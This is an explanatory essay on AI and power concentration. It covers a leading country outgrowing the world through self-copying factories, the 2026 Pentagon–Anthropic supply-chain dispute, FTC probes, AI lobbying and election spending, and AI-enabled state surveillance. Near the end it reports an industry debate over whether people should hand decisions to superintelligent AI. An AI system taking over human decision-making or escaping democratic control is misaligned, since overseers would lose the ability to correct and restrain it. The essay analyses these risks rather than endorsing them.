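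Export controls help a country more than a company, because they hold back Chinese developers without changing how American developers stand relative to each other. To pull far ahead, a single developer would have to outpace competitors that have similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and can see roughly what it is selling. High training costs could reduce the number of these competitors, but only if some failed or merged. On present evidence, one country is much more likely to get far ahead than one developer, unless a developer completes the feedback loop first and keeps it secret.

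### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country far enough ahead in AI might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, because small differences in growth add up over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's.

AI could make the differences much larger. Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, about the current US share, and the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% a year.

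| Leader's growth rate | Years until it outproduces everyone else combined | Years until it produces 99% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 87 |
| 30% | 5 | 24 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 9 |

If the leader's economy grew 30% a year, it would be about 600 times its starting size after 24 years. The rest of the world would be twice as rich as at the start but nearly irrelevant, so power would shift to the leader without anyone getting poorer.

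No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year, but one might if its factories could build more factories without workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can each produce a copy of themselves in two years. If three quarters of them copy themselves and the rest make other things, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years, or 32% a year. Some real factories have been built in less than two years, such as Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took ten months.

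If growth keeps accelerating, a leading country can pull further ahead of a rival even when both follow exactly the same growth path, for the same reason that the gap between the two developers widened earlier. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy examples, a leader one step ahead on the curve has an economy about 20 times as large as its rival's at one point, and about 150 times as large one step later.

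### Trade, copying, raw materials and war

The calculation assumes that fast growth stays inside one country, but trade would spread it. Forethought points out that if everyone had the same AI, a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. A country or alliance would have to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already produce that much together. The United States alone might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

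Even then, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to learn to build ASML's machines before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought thinks a leading country might accept the damage, perhaps by withdrawing gradually, because a few bad years would matter little if its economy then doubled every year. This is less convincing if the economy grew by 30% a year. Recovering from Forethought's illustrative loss of two thirds of output would then take more than four years, longer than politicians facing an election would wait.

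Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to one country pulling far ahead. China, Japan and South Korea grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. A country that sells robots abroad can't easily stop the buyers from taking them apart. If copying let the rest of the world grow at 20% while the leader grew at 30%, the leader would need 14 years to overtake everyone else combined and 71 years to reach 99% of world output.

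The leading country's own companies would probably do much to spread its technology abroad. Forethought describes a scenario in which American AI systems teach workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so AI companies would find many of their best customers there, and in this example the robots would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. If there were only one, it could keep most of the profit and perhaps use it to buy the factories.

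To prevent this, a government would have to forbid profitable sales and annoy its allies to gain a larger share of the world economy later. Democracies rarely have that much discipline. Forethought expects such an effort mainly from an alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind, or from a small group that had already seized power in the leading country. Members of an alliance might hesitate to begin, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

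Raw materials are a weaker obstacle in the long run than they appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels supplying a hundred times the world's current energy use would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits. They expect better mining and substitutes to make up the difference, since the Earth's crust contains far more copper in lower-grade ore. But new mines take many years to open, and a 30% growth rate leaves little time. In the meantime, countries with copper or lithium could charge high prices, unless the leader had quietly bought the deposits before their owners realized what they would be worth.

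A leader might eventually seek energy in space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Forethought suspects that space would help an already dominant country stay dominant, but doubts that it would make a country dominant in the first place.

The other countries might also use force. Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves this out, but it may be the most important limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a country about to fall permanently behind could decide to fight while it still had a chance. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a country doesn't need a large economy to keep the ones it already has. In the 30% example, rivals could see from the growth figures that they had about five years before the leader outproduced them all. A leader that took this danger seriously would have a reason to share its technology, unless it believed it could build defences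 that would stop an attack.

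## Can governments and the public restrain those who control AI?

Other countries might threaten force against a country that pulled too far ahead in AI, but its own people would have to rely on courts, elections and officials to restrain whoever controlled the technology. Events in the United States tested all three in 2026. The government was able to punish an AI company that refused its demands, and the industry's spending mostly failed to win close elections. It is much less clear who could stop a government from using AI against its own citizens.

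### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion.

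Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that lets officials exclude suppliers who might endanger government systems. Congress passed it amid worries about foreign companies such as the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to allow the law's use against Anthropic, an American company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger. Every developer that keeps control of its models has that ability, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them.

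A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in August, finding that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. It argues that the appeals panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

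In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that a two-to-one panel ruling is not always final.

The government could punish Anthropic but couldn't make it accept the clause. Anthropic could refuse because it had so many other customers, and its revenue kept growing quickly while the department was removing its products. A company that depended on military contracts would probably have given in. But Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the government, which could buy AI from a rival with fewer conditions. Competition between developers makes it harder for any of them to limit what a government does.

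### Subpoenas, promises and a disputed request

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, used a less drastic power. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A court can order companies to comply with such demands, so the FTC can learn a good deal about how AI companies work without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But it has so far only sought information, and an investigation restrains a company only if the company expects consequences.

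The companies also made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start work before the standards they are meant to apply are settled.

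Companies may be under more pressure to comply with the accord than the word "voluntary" suggests. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and after Anthropic's experience no company can assume that annoying the administration will have no consequences. But this pressure depends on officials' choices, and a president who lost interest in the accord could let it lapse without anyone else's approval.

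A dispute over cryptography in December showed how much officials depend on what companies tell them. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic, and both companies told the government. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged everyone to move faster to newer encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

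*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) described restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards against models helping to develop attacks, but announced no pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

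Whatever the administration asked for, it seems to have relied on persuasion. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded by reminding the companies of their commitments under the accord. This worked well enough with companies that wanted to cooperate, and that had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. We can learn little from this case about whether persuasion would restrain a company that found something more useful to itself and kept quiet.

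The government may have more control than the published rules suggest. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of the government's approach. If his account is right, officials can already stop a release. But outsiders couldn't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had angered the president.

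### What the industry's political money achieved

AI companies have been spending more to influence the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 61% more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The report puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026. Other counts cover different companies and periods, so their figures overlap and can't be added together (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, relaying the Financial Times; Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026; Issue One, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026).

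| Who | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First half | $2.22 million, almost double |
| Anthropic | First half | $3.53 million, almost triple |
| Microsoft | First half | about $5 million |
| Google | First half | about $6.5 million |
| Meta | Third quarter | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | Third quarter | about $7.5 million |
| 11 technology and AI companies with their trade associations | First quarter | $20 million |

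These sums are small for such companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3.53 million about every half hour, so lobbying could grow many times before it became a noticeable expense.

The companies, their executives and their investors put much more into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $250 million total in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, and the remaining $80 million is consistent with Stan's figure.

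The AI money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) described the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, although Anthropic barred the use of its donations to an associated nonprofit for elections. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

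More than a quarter of the $79 million went into one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $21.3 million from the two networks together. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores. Other legislators may still have noticed that sponsoring an AI law can lead to heavy spending against them.

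It did worse in November. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. That night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

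Election results don't fully measure influence, however. By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count, and Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. White explains this strategy by pointing to the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money spent on a sure winner can buy the winner's goodwill even though it can't change the result. Whether it did will become clear only when Congress votes on AI bills.

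The billionaires who defeated California's wealth tax spent nearly five times as much on that one measure as AI super PACs spent on all 68 seats. They were also on the same side, whereas the two AI networks often spent against each other. An industry that agreed on what it wanted and concentrated its money on one decision could do much better than AI companies did in 2026.

### How governments use AI to control citizens

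Voters can punish companies and politicians only if they can still organize. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, offers some of the best evidence on how AI affects that ability. They combined records of Chinese government purchases of facial-recognition AI with news data on protests and other unrest in the same areas, and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest.

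To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used weather that makes protests more likely, since governments can't control it. This weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition technology than in areas that hadn't. This is better evidence than a count of protests before and after a purchase, but it is not conclusive, because areas that invested heavily in cameras may have strengthened their policing in other ways too.

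The purchases also helped the companies. Firms that won a government contract released about 49% more software products in the following two years than before, including products for commercial customers, and they became more likely to export. In this case, government demand for repression funded innovation that made repression more effective, although many people have hoped that repressive governments would fall behind in technology because repression stifles innovation.

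The data predate today's language models, which can also read what people write and listen to what they say. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, uses the Stasi, the East German secret police, to illustrate what such surveillance used to cost. Toward its end, the Stasi had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants watching 16 million people, or about one for every 57. AI could monitor every citizen for a small fraction of that cost. Voelsen and Schade (2026), in *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie*, a policy paper from a German foreign-policy institute, also warn that AI could promote digital authoritarianism.

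Democracies have stronger courts, but those courts enforce existing law, and much surveillance is legal. American agencies can already buy people's location data from commercial brokers. They haven't used it to watch everyone, partly because no agency has had enough staff to analyze it all. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have kept a limit in place after AI removed that obstacle. The "any lawful use" clause would leave any limit to laws written before one was needed.

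### Why a check on companies can strengthen a president

The main American checks on AI companies all belong to the president or to people the president appoints. People worried about the power of those companies might therefore hesitate to welcome a government strong enough to overrule them.

| Check on AI companies | Who applies it | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Secretary of War | Courts, which have so far disagreed |
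| FTC investigation | Commissioners whom the president nominates | Courts |
| White House Accord | The White House and the companies | Mostly public opinion, since it is voluntary |
| Examination of unreleased models | The NSA | Unclear, since it is largely secret |

Congress designed the FTC to be less dependent on the president than the other agencies, with members from both parties. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans.

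If a president wanted to use AI to monitor political opponents, the company supplying it could refuse, much as officials and soldiers have sometimes refused orders. But the company would have strong reasons to comply if the president could exclude it from government business, investigate it and delay its next model. Each of those powers may be useful against a reckless company, but together they could let a president control what the company allows. By nonplus's estimate, most of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from routes involving heads of government, which is a reason for caution about who regulates AI companies as well as how strictly.

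Giving companies a veto isn't a good answer either. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another company might veto something the public badly needed. In a democracy, the legislature should decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance, and its decision should bind both the president and the companies. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to POGO, and about half of them aim to reduce harms. Bills that constrain only companies would not limit how the military uses AI.

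### AI that works for voters

AI could also help citizens monitor companies and governments. Page, an economist, suggests that voters could have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. This takes time and expertise today, but if it took much less of both, politicians might make fewer dubious claims. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched Rosie, a program that looks for suspicious expense claims by legislators and publishes what it finds.

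An experiment with about 3,000 people offers some support. Participants who used AI to look into political questions learned more and got better at telling true claims from false ones. But Page notes that the gains were comparable to those from ordinary internet search. So the experiment shows that AI can inform voters, but not that it will make them much harder to fool than search engines already did. The case for Rosie is stronger, because citizens would not read thousands of restaurant receipts themselves.

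Page sets two conditions. People's AI agents must serve their users' interests, and AI companies must have little central influence over what those agents tell users, which requires competition and transparency. The first condition is hard to verify from a single conversation. Voters could compare answers from rival companies' models, and independent groups could run open-weight models themselves. Neither approach would help much with a question on which every developer had the same interest.

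Third, Rosie depends on Brazil publishing the expense claims. AI can search public records for wrongdoing, but not records that a government keeps secret. If the NSA is turning down new models in private, no voter's AI agent can check whether it does so fairly. Finally, citizens need a way to act on what they learn. Better information is most valuable where courts and elections still work, and much less useful to people living under the surveillance that Beraja and his colleagues studied.

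### What company leaders say about their power

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a public debate in the AI industry in November 2026 about whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic believed that sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman against losing "agency and control".

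Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

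All three men said they wanted humans in charge, but that goal doesn't specify which humans. A president with an AI police force would meet it, as would a chief executive with sole control of a company's AI models. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes is more useful because it partly specifies who should decide.

In a podcast interview in February, Amodei also said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, adds that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping the pledge would greatly reduce their fortunes but not necessarily their control, because their majority of the votes on general shareholder matters comes from a special share that carries no right to profit.

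Employees may restrain company leaders more than pledges do. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, October 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who challenge executives, influence policy and complicate negotiations with Washington. Any deal the companies make may also have to satisfy these researchers, since the companies can't build better models without them. Workers have always had this kind of power over employers who couldn't replace them, but the researchers' power may not last if AI can do their work. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September and speeds up development of the next model.

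### Signs that restraint is working or failing

The accord will be an early test of whether AI companies can be restrained. It would be working if an auditor found a serious problem, the company delayed or changed a model because of it, and the public learned what had happened. Meeting the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors would not show that. If every audit is confidential and every model is released on schedule, outsiders will have no reason to think the accord has changed anything.

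The Anthropic case will test the courts, whichever side wins. A government victory could still be reassuring if the judges required evidence of a real danger, proper notice and a chance to respond. It would be worrying if the ruling let a secretary exclude any contractor merely by asserting a risk, or if Anthropic won and officials ignored or evaded the ruling. If developers later quietly dropped their limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, that would be evidence that they believe no court can protect them.

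The best sign from Congress would be a law that limits the government's own use of AI and gives judges or opposition legislators the right to inspect its systems. A law that overrode state AI rules without replacing them would suggest that the industry had used its money to get from Congress what it couldn't get through elections.

Election results are harder to interpret, because voters have so far faced a divided industry and a government that still needed millions of people to carry out its decisions. Their success in November is good evidence that the public can restrain AI companies under those conditions. Restraint will have failed if a government loses a court case or an election and carries on anyway, using AI systems to do the work that its staff refuse to do.
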